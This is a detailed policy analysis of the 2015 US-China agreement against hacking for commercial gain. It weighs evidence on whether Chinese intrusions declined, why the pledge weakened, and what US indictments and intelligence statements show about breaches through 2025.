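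CrowdStrike's list has a more basic weakness as evidence about a decline, because eleven attempts in about three weeks mean little without a figure for the weeks before. CrowdStrike also counted attempts it had blocked, whereas FireEye counted only successful entries, so both firms could have been right. Three weeks is also very little time for an order from Beijing to reach every hacking unit. Brown and Yung, in The Diplomat's *Evaluating the US-China Cybersecurity Agreement, Part 3*, considered some delay certain.

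The Russian security firm Kaspersky Lab described the same weeks differently. Its research director, Costin Raiu, told Dark Reading (2016) that "immediately after the signing of the agreement, there was silence" in attacks on the United States. He then saw some "random noise", followed by complete silence in both the United States and Britain. Each firm was describing only the part of the internet it monitored. Alperovitch later revised his view. By October 2016, as Chua records, he was calling the change in China's behaviour "the biggest success we've had in this arena in 30 years".

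Oren Falkowitz, a former NSA analyst who ran the security company Area 1, told The Christian Science Monitor that FireEye was drawing conclusions from "a small sample size". This criticism is fair for the final months, when one intrusion more or less changes the count by a third. It is less convincing for the whole period, since chance alone is very unlikely to have reduced the count from 70 to fewer than five. A change in FireEye's customers or in the hackers' ability to hide could distort the trend much more than chance could.

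There was also official evidence against a decline. According to The Cipher Brief, citing CNN, the FBI found that cyber-enabled economic espionage rose 53% from 2014 to 2015, with 95% of the incidents linked to the Chinese government. That is hard to reconcile with FireEye's chart, unless the FBI's count included some older thefts that companies had only just reported. At the end of 2015, Segal noted that William Evanina, the head of US counterintelligence, had seen "no indication" of a change.

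American officials were more positive the following year. Admiral Rogers of the NSA testified in April 2016 that hacking from China had declined, and CIA director John Brennan said that summer that his colleagues were uncovering fewer attacks, according to MIT Technology Review. These agencies have sources that FireEye lacks. The security firm Symantec, quoted by Chua, reported in 2017 that its detections of Chinese espionage malware had "dropped considerably" after the agreement. In November 2018 an NSA official who accused China of breaking the pledge still said that attacks had dropped, according to Reuters' *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*.

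In August 2016 FireEye announced that it would lay off roughly a tenth of its staff, and its executives blamed the downturn in Chinese activity. Executives may prefer that explanation to admitting their own mistakes, but a security firm has little reason to falsely claim that hacking has declined. The evidence as a whole makes it very likely that visible Chinese hacking of American networks did fall.

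### Did the hackers go to Russia?

Some of the hacking may have shifted to other countries. Kaspersky counted 194 cases of Chinese hacking against Russian industries, including defence, nuclear power and aviation, in the first seven months of 2016, against 72 in the whole of 2015. The Japan Times (2016) calls this an almost threefold rise, but because the 2016 period is shorter, the monthly rate rose more than fourfold, from 6 cases to nearly 28. Reuters reports that one group, Mirage, appeared to have stopped hacking the American energy sector and turned to government and diplomatic targets in Russia and its neighbours.

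FireEye could easily have missed such a move, because a hacker who left an American network for a Russian one would have dropped out of its count. Russia is not among the 25 foreign countries where FireEye found compromises, although the company did see Chinese groups send deceptive emails to Russian defence and engineering organisations in 2015.

If the hackers were changing targets, attacks elsewhere should have risen as attacks on the United States fell. The dates don't fit well for the first part of the decline, because FireEye's count halved in the second half of 2014 and Kaspersky's big increase came in late 2015 and 2016. By then the American count was so low that relatively few hackers could have been left to move. The Russian targets also suggest military and diplomatic spying, although Raiu thought some groups were looking for new sources of intellectual property.

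CFR's *A Fancy Bear Finds Its Way Into the Middle Kingdom* suggests that the newcomers in Russia may have been freelancers for whom American targets had become off-limits. If so, the Russian figures would be evidence that the pledge, or the pressure behind it, had some effect on hackers in China, but nobody has shown who sent them.

### What changed in 2014?

Any explanation of the decline has to account for why it began in mid-2014. Public exposure explains that timing poorly. If Mandiant's APT1 report had frightened hackers away, the count should have dropped in 2013, but it rose that year and was still above 70 in April 2014. Exposure may have worked more slowly. FireEye thinks it gave the US government the public support it needed to confront Beijing. ASPI, an Australian security think tank, adds that China's top leaders may not have known the scale of the hacking or how easily outsiders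 could trace it.

The indictment of five PLA officers on May 19, 2014 fits the timing much better. The count of active intrusions should fall some time after such a shock, because hackers who stop entering new networks may stay in old ones for months. Chua found only one unbroken run of monthly falls in the chart, from August to December 2014, about when one would expect it. Segal reported at the end of 2015 that unnamed officials also believed the indictments had pushed commercial hacking from the PLA towards the MSS.

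But Xi was also changing the PLA for his own reasons. He had announced a campaign against corruption in January 2013, and the PLA units that sold stolen secrets were an obvious target. The 2014 indictment alleged that a state-owned company had hired Unit 61398 to build a secret database of corporate intelligence. The Cipher Brief adds that some of the groups hacking American companies were also hacking Chinese ones, and FireEye's 262 cases include a theft from a private Chinese conglomerate. A leader in Beijing would want to stop this even without American pressure.

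James Lewis found this explanation more convincing than the pledge. He told MIT Technology Review that China was keeping its word because it wanted a more modern and less corrupt army. He thought China as a whole lost little by giving up commercial hacking, but individual companies and PLA units lost a great deal.

An anti-corruption drive should gradually reduce hacking for private profit against targets in every country, not just America, and should not affect official spying. The decline was gradual, and FireEye saw it across its foreign victims too. However, the campaign began more than a year before the decline started, and because it lasted for years, it could be made to fit a decline at almost any date. A better test would be whether freelance hacking fell faster than hacking on orders, but FireEye's data can't be used for this test because the firm often could not tell the two apart.

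The reorganisation of the PLA is a separate explanation, but its best-known step came too late to have started the decline. On December 31, 2015, China created the Strategic Support Force, which brought most of the military's hackers under one command with its space and electronic warfare units. FireEye's count had already been falling for 18 months. Smaller steps came earlier. Xi took charge of a new leading group on internet security in February 2014, and that June the PLA set up a research centre for intelligence on cyberspace. It seems unlikely that either step ended intrusions into dozens of American networks within months.

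The reorganisation could still help explain why the count stayed low in early 2016. Michael Oppenheim, a manager at FireEye, told FCW that merging the PLA's hacking units might have caused an "administrative lull". In that case, hacking should pick up once the units have settled in. ASPI expects a more lasting change. It expects the PLA's former signals intelligence department, long a source of commercial hacking, to concentrate on preparing for war while the MSS takes over much of the spying. That would change who does the hacking more than it would permanently lower the total.

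### Pressure in the summer of 2015

The sanctions threat cannot explain the fall in 2014, because Obama did not sign the sanctions order until April 2015. If the threat reduced hacking, we would expect a sharp drop just before the summit, and there was one. Chua dates it to between July and September, so some of it may have come before the *Washington Post* revealed the sanctions plan on August 30, although Beijing had known about the order for months.

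Xi's wish for a smooth visit would also explain the drop, but hacking should then have rebounded after he returned home. FireEye had seen no rebound by May 2016. A lasting fear of sanctions could explain that, but so could the pledge, the lull in the PLA or intrusions that nobody had yet found. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's new chief executive, told Reuters that Mandiant's report, the indictments and the sanctions threat had "all contributed to a positive result".

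### Fewer hackers or quieter ones?

Another possibility is that Chinese hackers carried on but stopped getting caught. Michael Chertoff, a former secretary of homeland security, told MIT Technology Review that he could imagine Beijing ordering its hackers to "cool the hot-rodding" and to take anything valuable less conspicuously. Greg Austin, who has written a book on Chinese cyber policy, suggested in the same article that hackers had moved from "vacuum cleaner" spying to selected targets. They used to copy everything and sort it later, so a group seeking a solar panel design might take the price list too. More selective hackers would seem to commit less commercial theft even if nobody had ordered them to stop.

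The pledge may even have encouraged concealment. According to ASPI's *Careful what you wish for*, the pattern of Chinese hacking since 2015 reflects the leeway in the pledge's wording, including the condition that a government must not "knowingly" support theft. That condition gives a government a reason to avoid direct ties to its hackers.

If concealment explains the decline, the hackers who remain visible should be getting more skilful. Chua looked for this and found little evidence of it. One well-known group, APT3, was still using its old remote-access program in 2016 and relied on known flaws in ageing software. Another, APT10, had new tools, but one was a program anyone could download. FireEye likewise saw no coordinated change in methods across the 72 groups it studied, and one group attacked chemical companies from mid-2014 to June 2016 without changing its tools.

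This evidence is weaker than it looks because analysts can examine only the groups they catch, so the sample leaves out groups that learned to hide. The statements by Rogers and Brennan are better evidence because intelligence agencies can watch hackers from outside the victims' networks, so the NSA may detect hackers that FireEye misses. Concealment probably explains part of the decline, but it could explain all of it only if the hackers also evaded the agencies.

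Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* quotes Dave Aitel, a former NSA official, making the case for a smaller and better hacking force: "You don't have to hack EVERYTHING if you can hack ANYTHING." An American company with one very valuable secret would gain little from hackers becoming quieter and more selective.

### What did the agreement add?

If the pledge changed China's behaviour, commercial hacking should have fallen after September 25, 2015, while spying on governments and armed forces continued. FireEye's count kept falling, from about 10 to about 3. But its chart does not separate the two kinds of spying, and so few cases remained that there was little further decline to explain.

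The decline may also have led to the pledge. Daniel McWhorter, FireEye's chief intelligence strategist, told MIT Technology Review that the agreement was feasible for China "because they had already changed direction". Xi would have been giving up something he had largely stopped wanting, or had decided to bring under control anyway. But governments often start to comply with agreements before they sign them. If Chinese officials told hackers to hold back that summer because a deal was coming, the agreement caused part of the drop before the summit.

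Chua made the most detailed attempt to measure the agreement's effect, comparing the nine months before the pledge with the nine months after it. The count fell 57% in the first period, from 35 to 15, and 70% in the second, from 10 to 3. It also varied much less from month to month in the second period. He concluded that the agreement sped up the decline and made it steadier, but was not a turning point.

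The data don't fully support this. In absolute terms the fall slowed, from a drop of 20 compromises to a drop of 7. Chua estimated his values by eye from a chart, and if the last one were 4 instead of 3, the second fall would be 60%, almost the same as the first. Compromises discovered later would shrink it further. The steadiness is also unsurprising, because a count of about 5 cannot fall by 10.

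Chua also used Hackmageddon, a public log of cyberattacks worldwide. The monthly average of recorded attacks rose by 16% from 2014 to 2015, to about 85, and by only 4% the year after. He thought the slower growth might reflect Chinese restraint, if hackers elsewhere behaved as before. The log does not separate Chinese attacks from the rest, so the slower growth could have come from any country.

To isolate the pledge's effect, a researcher would need a comparison group, such as Chinese hacking of American government agencies, which the pledge permits. If hacking of American companies fell after September 2015 and hacking of agencies did not, that would be good evidence that the pledge mattered. No published study appears to have made this comparison. *Responding to Chinese Economic Espionage* (Faesen, Sweijs and colleagues, 2020) attributes what it calls a significant but short-lived drop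 to the indictments, the sanctions threat and the promise of better relations with Washington. It is a case study that interprets the sequence of events, and it does not estimate how much each factor contributed.

Russia's agreement with China, made in May 2015, is a rough comparison. It was meant to end all hacking between the two countries. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Dark Reading that China had violated it almost immediately, and Kaspersky counted far more Chinese attacks on Russian industry the following year. The American agreement was narrower, and the United States backed it with indictments and a threat of sanctions. This suggests that American pressure had more effect than China's promise, though the two cases differ in too many ways to be sure.

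## When did the hacking resume, and how strong is the evidence of a breach?

Some Chinese hackers kept stealing from foreign companies after September 2015, and US officials saw the hacking become more widespread again from about late 2017. The first well-documented theft that looks like a breach of the pledge began in December 2015. It is much harder to show that the government was behind such thefts and wanted them to help Chinese companies. The most complete case, which prosecutors made public in 2021, has apparently never come to trial.

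Stealing files would breach the pledge if the government meant them to help a company, even if no company received them. Delivery would be the best evidence of that intent, so the table lists it beside the other links. Every entry in the table is an allegation.

| Hacking case | State role | Theft after September 2015 | Commercial purpose | Delivery to a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boyusec (charged 2017) | Not alleged | Yes, from one of three victims | Inferred from the files taken | No recipient named |
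| Aircraft engines (October 2018) | Two MSS officers charged | No, the charged hacking ended in May 2015 | A state-owned firm was developing a similar engine | Not alleged |
| APT10 (December 2018) | Hackers worked "in association with" the MSS | Campaign ran into 2018 | Inferred from the victims' industries | No recipient named |
| Hainan (July 2021) | Three MSS officers charged | Campaign ran into 2018 | Included winning contracts for state-owned firms | No recipient named |

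Prosecutors often file charges years after a theft, so the cluster of cases in 2017 and 2018 does not mean that hacking jumped in those years.

### Boyusec and the Trimble files

In November 2017 prosecutors in Pittsburgh unsealed an indictment of Wu Yingzhuo, Dong Hao and Xia Lei, who worked for Boyusec, an internet security firm in Guangzhou. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Three Chinese Hackers Who Work At Internet Security Firm* describes charges involving three victims over six years, but most of the conduct is too old or too loosely dated to bear on whether the pledge was broken. In 2011 the hackers allegedly set up a rule at Moody's Analytics that forwarded a prominent employee's email to their accounts, and Xia was allegedly still reading that email in 2014. They also allegedly took about 407 gigabytes of commercial data from Siemens in 2015, but the department did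 not specify the month.

The third victim, Trimble, was developing satellite navigation technology to make location data on mobile devices more accurate. Wu allegedly entered its network in January 2016 and stole trade secrets. Between December 2015 and March 2016, the group took at least 275 megabytes of data, including hundreds of files that would have spared a competitor millions of dollars in research. That is a tiny fraction of the data taken from Siemens, but it is the relevant theft here because it came after the agreement. It also happened while FireEye's count of active intrusions was near its lowest point. FireEye had described a group packing up navigational software data at an American high-tech corporation by March 2016. It did not name the victim, which may have been Trimble.

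The date and the commercial value of the Trimble files are therefore fairly clear, but the Chinese state's involvement is not. *U.S. Indicts Three Chinese For Alleged Cyberattacks on Moody's, Siemens* (Viswanatha, 2017) noted that prosecutors had not specified whether the men had any connection to the Chinese government. Outside analysts think they did. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Indictment of APT 3 threat actors* (2017) records a belief that Boyusec works for the MSS, and its title identifies the men as part of APT3, a group that security firms had followed for years. The Trimble theft was very probably a breach if the MSS ordered it, but an ordinary crime if the three men were working for themselves.

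### The Section 301 findings

The Trump administration made its broadest accusation in a trade case. In 2017 the US Trade Representative opened an investigation into Chinese technology practices under Section 301, a provision of American trade law. A presidential memorandum of March 2018 (Federal Register, 2018) listed as the investigation's fourth finding that China "conducts and supports unauthorized intrusions into, and theft from," the networks of US companies. The memorandum said the stolen material included technical data, negotiating positions and internal communications, and it directed the Trade Representative to prepare tariffs.

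This finding does not depend on the pledge. The Trade Representative had to decide whether Chinese practices were unreasonable or discriminatory and whether they burdened or restricted US commerce. A theft from 2010 or a theft for the armed forces could count towards that. The memorandum lists both military modernisation and economic development among the goals that the stolen information served. So the finding could be correct even if every theft after September 2015 had a military purpose.

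The evidence from after the pledge was thin. The Trade Representative's report gave only one specific example from after 2015, the Boyusec indictment (Mitchell, 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*). Christopher Painter, the State Department's former top cyber official, told Mitchell it was "not clear" from the report that China had violated the agreement. Painter said it would be a real concern if the administration could conclude that the theft was state action rather than the work of people merely "associated" with the government.

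In November 2018 the Trade Representative reported in an update that China had taken no steps to change its practices, according to the National Law Review. The office was still repeating the hacking finding in its 2025 report on foreign trade barriers. The repetition shows that US policy has not changed, but it adds no new evidence about any particular theft.

### Aircraft engines

On October 30, 2018, prosecutors in San Diego announced a contrasting case, in which the alleged state role was strong but the alleged hacking ended before the September 2015 agreement. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Intelligence Officers and Their Recruited Hackers and Insiders Conspired to Steal* names two officers of the MSS's Jiangsu bureau, Zha Rong and Chai Meng, who allegedly ran a team of hackers from January 2010 to May 2015. Their main target was a turbofan engine for commercial airliners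 that a French manufacturer was developing with an American company.

The hackers had help inside the French manufacturer's office in Suzhou. In January 2014 an employee there, Tian Xi, allegedly infected a company computer with malware that an MSS officer had given him. A month later the office's head of IT, Gu Gen, warned the conspirators that foreign police had alerted the company. The same day, the hackers had the internet domain linking them to the malware deleted.

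Commercial intent is easier to infer here than in most hacking cases, because a Chinese state-owned aerospace company was trying to build a comparable airliner engine at the time. Prosecutors did not say that the company received the files. One of the hackers, Zhang Zhang-Gui, also allegedly gave the team's malware to a friend, who used it to attack a San Diego technology company for their own criminal ends.

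None of this broke the pledge, because it all happened earlier. But the last episode that prosecutors charged ended four months before the summit, when a parts maker in Oregon found the malware and removed it. Prosecutors gave no sign that Beijing had told the team to stop.

### APT10 and the service providers

The APT10 case, unsealed on December 20, 2018, is the closest the U.S. government has come to an official finding of a breach. Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong belonged to APT10, a hacking group that prosecutors say was active from 2006 into 2018. They worked for a company in Tianjin and, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged*, acted in association with the ministry's Tianjin bureau.

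From about 2014 the group attacked managed service providers, which are companies that run other organisations' computer systems remotely. It first put malware disguised as ordinary operating system files on a provider's machines and stole administrators' passwords. It used those passwords to enter the networks of the provider's clients. It packed useful files into encrypted archives and moved them through other computers belonging to the provider or its clients before taking them out. One intrusion could open the networks of many companies, and the campaign reached victims in at least 12 countries. The intrusions were also hard to spot because a client expects its provider's administrators to log in. If many hackers switched to attacking providers, the number of detected intrusions could fall while the amount of stolen data rose.

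Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, said that the alleged activity "violates the commitment that China made". In *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, he based his claim of a commercial motive on "Made in China 2025", an industrial policy that lists ten advanced manufacturing industries for promotion. Many of the companies that Chinese defendants had recently targeted were in those industries.

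This is suggestive but not conclusive. Ten broad industries cover a large part of any modern economy, so many victims would fall within them by chance. Some of these industries also matter to the armed forces. APT10 also targeted NASA and the US Navy, from which it took the personal details of more than 100,000 people, so at least part of its work was ordinary national-security espionage. But its victims through the service providers included a mining company, a drilling company and an automotive supplier, and it is hard to think of a military reason for stealing from all of them. The announcement gives dates for the campaign as a whole but not for each client's loss.

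Rosenstein said the Justice Department had announced three other cases involving a branch of the MSS in the last few months of 2018, apparently the same three it had listed in October. One was the engine hacking. The others involved an MSS officer who allegedly tried to steal trade secrets about aircraft engines and an army recruit charged with working for an MSS officer. The cases are good evidence that the MSS was active, but none of them includes a charge of hacking after the pledge.

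### Four American positions in 2018

American officials described China's compliance differently that year. The Trade Representative found in March that China was conducting and supporting theft. In July the State Department told Mitchell that it was "closely monitoring" China's adherence, cited no specific violation and said more talks were possible. James Lewis said in the same article that "most people think" the deal "is holding".

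On August 21, Michael Moss, deputy director of the government's centre for combining intelligence on cyber threats, gave a Senate subcommittee the intelligence agencies' view. He said in his *Statement for the Record* (Moss, 2018) that Chinese activity continued "at volumes lower than before" the 2015 commitments. In February, the agencies had written "significantly lower" in an almost identical sentence of their annual threat assessment. Moss did not explain why the word "significantly" was missing, and one missing adverb is weak evidence, but the change fits what another official said that autumn.

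That official was Rob Joyce, senior adviser for cybersecurity at the NSA. Asked on November 8 whether China was violating the agreement, he replied "We think they are", according to Reuters. He added that the question was not black and white. China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, he said, but attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015. MeriTalk reported him saying "I don't know that a switch was flipped," but that behaviour had eroded over the past year. According to Bloomberg, Joyce also said that people based in China were behind the new attempts and that the government itself was only sometimes responsible, a qualification that most coverage dropped.

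Most of these statements are compatible, because the officials were comparing different periods and answering different questions. Suppose that Chinese groups entered 100 American networks in the year before the pledge, 20 in 2017 and 40 in 2018. Hacking would have doubled in a year but still be 60% below its level before the pledge. If five of the 40 intrusions were thefts that the Chinese government ordered to help its companies, China would also be in breach of the pledge, which doesn't allow even a few violations.

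Moss said that most detected operations against private industry hit defence contractors cleared for secret work, or IT and communications firms that serve networks worldwide. Spying on the contractors is usually national-security espionage. The IT and communications firms resemble the service providers in the APT10 case, where the purpose depends on what the hackers take from the providers' clients. Because Moss was describing only most operations, his statement could be accurate even if some of the others breached the agreement.

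The agencies also had different jobs. The Trade Representative was building a case for tariffs, while the State Department was trying to continue a dialogue. Painter had left government by then and could not see all the intelligence available to the NSA. Only Lewis's view is hard to reconcile with Joyce's, and the two were given four months apart. An unnamed industry source told Mitchell that observable theft had "decreased but not gone away", which may be the best summary of the summer's evidence. Even after Joyce spoke, the Council on Foreign Relations wrote only that Chinese hackers had "apparently restarted" stealing intellectual property.

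### The record since 2018

On July 19, 2021, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and other allies jointly criticised Chinese hacking. The White House said with high confidence that hackers affiliated with the MSS had exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server program, to enter tens of thousands of computers. The EU said that hackers had worked from Chinese territory to steal intellectual property and spy, but did not say that Beijing had directed them, and NATO only acknowledged its members' accusations. The Exchange attack was also so indiscriminate that it provides little evidence about commercial intent.

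An indictment unsealed the same day is better evidence. The Justice Department charged three officers of the MSS's Hainan bureau and a hacker at a front company over a hacking campaign that ran from 2011 to 2018. According to prosecutors, the group stole information on specialty chemicals, autonomous vehicles and aircraft servicing, as well as information to help Chinese state-owned enterprises win contracts abroad, including contracts for high-speed railways. Stealing information to win a railway contract is hard to explain on military grounds. The case has named intelligence officers and an explicit commercial purpose, but a court would still need to know which thefts came after September 2015.

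Later evidence is more mixed. In 2022 the security firm Cybereason described a Chinese group that had taken hundreds of gigabytes of designs, formulas and manufacturing data from companies in North America, Europe and Asia. In July 2025 another firm, Proofpoint, reported that several China-aligned groups had sent phishing emails to Taiwanese semiconductor companies that spring. Chip secrets are valuable to both manufacturers and armed forces, and neither firm could show who would use the data. Also in July 2025, Italian police arrested Xu Zewei, whom American prosecutors accuse of stealing COVID-19 research from US universities in 2020 and 2021 on the orders of the MSS's Shanghai bureau. Even if the Chinese government ordered the theft, it might have wanted vaccine research for public health as much as for its drug companies.

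In their March 2025 threat assessment, US intelligence agencies called China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American networks. They also said that China had stolen hundreds of gigabytes of intellectual property from companies on three continents to get past technological hurdles. The official American view remains that commercial theft continues. The agencies did not publish a count of such thefts or a comparison with the level before 2015, so outsiders cannot tell whether commercial hacking has returned to its old volume.

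### Theft by insiders

Courts have tested evidence of theft by employees much more often than evidence of hacking, because employees can be arrested. In November 2021 an American jury convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of the same Jiangsu bureau that prosecutors blame for the engine hacking. He had tried to obtain fan-blade technology from GE Aviation by cultivating one of its engineers, mostly in 2017. The state role, the date and the commercial value of the technology are all well established in this case. But Xu was recruiting a person rather than breaking into a network, so the case falls outside the hacking pledge. It does conflict with the two governments' 2015 declaration on intellectual property, which is not limited to hacking.

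Two cases involving chips show that the strength of the evidence depends on the details of each case. In November 2018 prosecutors charged Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned Chinese chipmaker, over memory designs that employees had taken from the American company Micron. Unlike in the hacking cases, prosecutors named an alleged recipient, but a judge acquitted the company in 2024. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade secret theft. He had copied files about Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while working with Chinese start-ups. The jury found that he meant to benefit China, but prosecutors did not have to prove that anyone in its government had directed him.

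Counts of "Chinese economic espionage" usually mix hacking with thefts by people who already had a password. Rosenstein said that China was involved in more than 90% of the Justice Department's economic espionage cases over seven years, but that figure includes such thefts and covers years before the pledge.

### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

The two Chinese campaigns that have most alarmed Washington since 2023 did not breach the pledge. One is Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a group that entered American power, water, transport and communications networks. US agencies concluded in 2024 that the group was preparing to disrupt those networks in a crisis or war. It was not seeking business secrets. It may have broken the peacetime promise on critical infrastructure that Glaser and Vitello reported, but that promise is not part of the pledge.

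Salt Typhoon broke into telephone and internet companies and collected call records, the communications of some senior politicians and information from the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps. The victims were private firms, but the hackers were apparently using them to spy on their customers. Though damaging, this was national-security espionage. It would have breached the agreement only if the hackers had also taken, say, a network operator's technical designs to help a Chinese competitor, and US agencies have not publicly accused them of that.

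### China's denials and its charges against the United States

China has denied the accusations throughout. After Joyce's remarks in 2018, the Foreign Ministry's Hua Chunying said the accusations "lack factual basis", Reuters reported. Such denials are weak evidence either way, because a government would issue them whether or not the accusations were true. Beijing also publicly dismissed the Volt Typhoon story as an American invention, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had later come close to admitting in a private meeting that Volt Typhoon was theirs.

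China has also accused the United States of hacking. In 2022 Chinese investigators said that the NSA had hacked Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does aerospace and defence research, and in 2023 the MSS said that the NSA had been inside Huawei's servers since 2009. Even if both claims are true, neither shows a breach of the agreement, because the targets have obvious intelligence value.

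A Chinese accusation from December 2024 is closer to the conduct the pledge covered. The country's computer emergency response team, CNCERT, said that a suspected US intelligence agency had stolen trade secrets from an advanced materials institute and from a large company in smart energy and digital information. The charge resembles those Washington makes against Beijing and has the same gap, because CNCERT did not identify an American company that had received the secrets. Chinese reports have also tended to give outsiders less evidence to check than American ones. Dakota Cary of the American security firm SentinelOne reviewed the Chinese reports in 2024 and found that they mostly recycled leaked American documents and offered little technical evidence of their own.

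There is no public evidence that the United States has hacked a company since 2015 to help an American competitor. A directive that Obama signed in January 2014 bars US agencies from collecting foreign trade secrets to give US companies a commercial advantage, and President Joe Biden repeated the ban in a 2022 executive order. American agencies also have less reason to do it, since they would have to choose which of several rival private firms to favour, and the chosen firm's employees might reveal the help. But both rules allow the agencies to collect the same secrets for national security, so China still has to trust that the agencies don't pass any to American firms.

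## Why did the pledge lose its hold?

The pledge probably weakened mainly because, after 2015, Chinese hackers became harder to catch and the American threat to punish them became less believable. It is much harder to say whether China's leaders ever meant to keep the pledge, because a government that always planned to cheat could have behaved much like one that later changed its mind.

Any explanation has to fit the order of events. According to *Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020), American researchers began reporting more Chinese theft of trade secrets in late 2017 and early 2018. Rob Joyce of the NSA was describing the same period when he said in November 2018 that China's behaviour had eroded over the past year.

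| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2015 | China publishes Made in China 2025 |
| September 2015 | Obama and Xi announce the pledge |
| December 2015 | The theft from Trimble begins; China reorganises the PLA |
| November 2016 | Donald Trump wins the US election |
| August 2017 | Washington opens the Section 301 investigation |
| October 2017 | The ministerial dialogue meets, apparently for the last time |
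| Late 2017 | Reports of commercial hacking start to rise |
| July 2018 | The first Section 301 tariffs take effect |
| December 2018 | Washington formally accuses China of breaking the pledge |

### Did Beijing ever mean to stop?

In *A New Old Threat*, Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the return of Chinese commercial espionage. In the first, Beijing never intended to give it up and "just intended to stop getting caught". It already planned to move the work from the PLA's easily detected hackers to more skilled ones at the MSS, and the pledge let it gain diplomatically from that move. The pledge also saved Xi's state visit.

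China certainly gave up little by making the pledge. A 2016 commentary in The Cipher Brief pointed out that China had admitted no past hacking, and that nothing suggested its leaders had come to see private companies as illegitimate targets. The Trimble theft began within three months of the pledge, and APT10's campaign against service providers started before the pledge and continued after it. Goldsmith and Williams (2018), in *The Failure of the United States’ Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, also doubt that the deal did much. One of their examples of continued theft is weak, though, because the passport numbers that hackers took from the hotel chain Marriott are far more useful for tracking people than for competing with Marriott.

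The hacking did not pick up again until about two years after the visit, which counts against this reading. In April 2017 Dmitri Alperovitch of CrowdStrike told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese hacks of American companies had dropped by more than 90% in a year and a half. Better concealment may explain some of that drop. But if all of it was a ruse to save the visit, China kept the ruse up long after the visit was over.

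### Did the trade conflict end China's restraint?

Segal and Laskai's second explanation is that China complied while it had something to gain from good relations, and stopped when the Trump administration restricted its investments and put tariffs on its exports. They note that Chinese attacks in Southeast Asia rose in 2015 even as attacks on American networks fell, which suggests that the restraint depended on diplomacy. Ross Rustici of the security firm Cybereason told C4ISRNET that China had made the deal because it feared sanctions or tariffs, and that once Trump started a trade war, it saw that its companies were being penalised anyway.

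The resurgence in hacking was under way by about the end of 2017, so the July 2018 tariffs cannot have started it. At most, they prolonged or worsened it. The trade conflict could still explain the resurgence if Chinese leaders saw it coming. Trump had threatened a 45% tariff during his campaign, and the Section 301 investigation opened a few months before the reports of hacking rose. Geller, writing in Politico, dates the return of the hacking to the growth of trade tensions after the election.

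Some experts had predicted this. In April 2017 Robert Silvers, a former cybersecurity official at the Department of Homeland Security, told the Los Angeles Times that the agreement was "fragile" and that China might reconsider if it felt cornered. But the looser version of this explanation is hard to refute, since the US and China nearly always have some quarrel that could be blamed. Relations were also not especially bad in late 2017. Trump made a state visit to Beijing that November, about when the year of erosion that Joyce described began.

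Burke (2021) suggests in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* that Xi may have seen the pledge as a personal commitment to Obama that expired when Trump took office. China's public conduct does not fit this explanation well. China made a similar commitment to Australia in April 2017, and that October it restated the pledge in full with Trump's officials.

### From the PLA to the MSS

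Another explanation is that the lull was the gap between one set of hackers leaving and another taking over. US officials were already describing such a change at the end of 2015, though *Three Scenarios for Understanding Changing PLA Activity in Cyberspace* warned at the time that firm conclusions were hard to draw. In February 2016, The Christian Science Monitor's *China bolsters state hacking powers* described a new report that Xi might be giving the security and intelligence agencies a larger role in hacking foreign companies.

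The PLA had also become embarrassed by its reputation for commercial theft. ASPI cites Hao Yeli, a Chinese major general who wrote in early 2016 about the need for a more "positive image" and complained about the presumption that China's military hackers mainly steal intellectual property.

Kozy (2022), a former FBI and CrowdStrike analyst, explains in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* that the MSS was better suited to the work because it uses contractors alongside its own staff. Contractors are easier to recruit because they need not enlist, live in dormitories or do physical training. The ministry can also end operations quickly, and investigators who trace an operation find a private company.

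The MSS also had better tools, because one of its bureaus runs the centre that reviews software for the Chinese government. Security companies that want government contracts have to deal with the centre, so the ministry learns which researchers are finding serious flaws. It can then have hackers exploit a flaw before it becomes public, when defenders rarely detect such attacks. According to Kozy, APT40, a group that worked for the ministry's Hainan branch, used one flaw a month before a Chinese company publicly reported it.

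The dates fit fairly well. If the PLA's hackers withdrew around 2015 and the MSS needed a couple of years to expand, commercial hacking would dip and then return in late 2017 with different people behind it. Most defendants in the 2017 and 2018 hacking cases had known or suspected ties to the MSS. But Kozy dates the MSS's preparations for the aircraft engine campaign to between 2010 and 2012, so it was expanding work it had already begun. The PLA did not withdraw entirely, either. In 2020 prosecutors charged four of its members with hacking the American credit bureau Equifax in 2017 and stealing trade secrets along with the personal data of about 145 million people.

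### Did industrial policy make theft more valuable?

American officials often link the hacking to Made in China 2025, as Rosenstein did when he announced the APT10 charges. Kozy describes how such plans can become orders to hack. Planners identify technologies that China lacks, and a state agency for the defence industry probably turns the list into requirements for the intelligence services.

The plan came out four months before the pledge, so its publication cannot explain why hacking fell and then rose. The plan might have mattered more as its deadlines approached. American policy may also have made theft more valuable by closing off legal ways to get the same technology. In September 2017, for example, Trump blocked a Chinese-backed purchase of the American chipmaker Lattice.

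The value of theft could also have fallen. According to a FireEye analysis in The Cipher Brief in early 2017, China had learned from the Soviet Union, which stole Western technology for decades but never built an industry that could keep up. Companies that can rely on stolen designs have less reason to invent their own, and a country with valuable patents wants others to respect them. Testing whether industrial policy drove the return to theft would require comparing the industries that hackers targeted before and after 2015, but the public figures are too patchy for that.

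### The threat that was not renewed

The threat of sanctions had helped to produce the pledge, but it began to fade as soon as China agreed. According to the Los Angeles Times, once China agreed to a public promise, the American side said privately that it would not pursue sanctions. Officials continued to make the threat in public for a while. *Chinese hackers could face U.S. criminal charges says DOJ official* (Abdollah, 2015) reported that in November 2015 John Carlin of the Justice Department said Washington could consider charges or sanctions if Chinese hackers violated the agreement.

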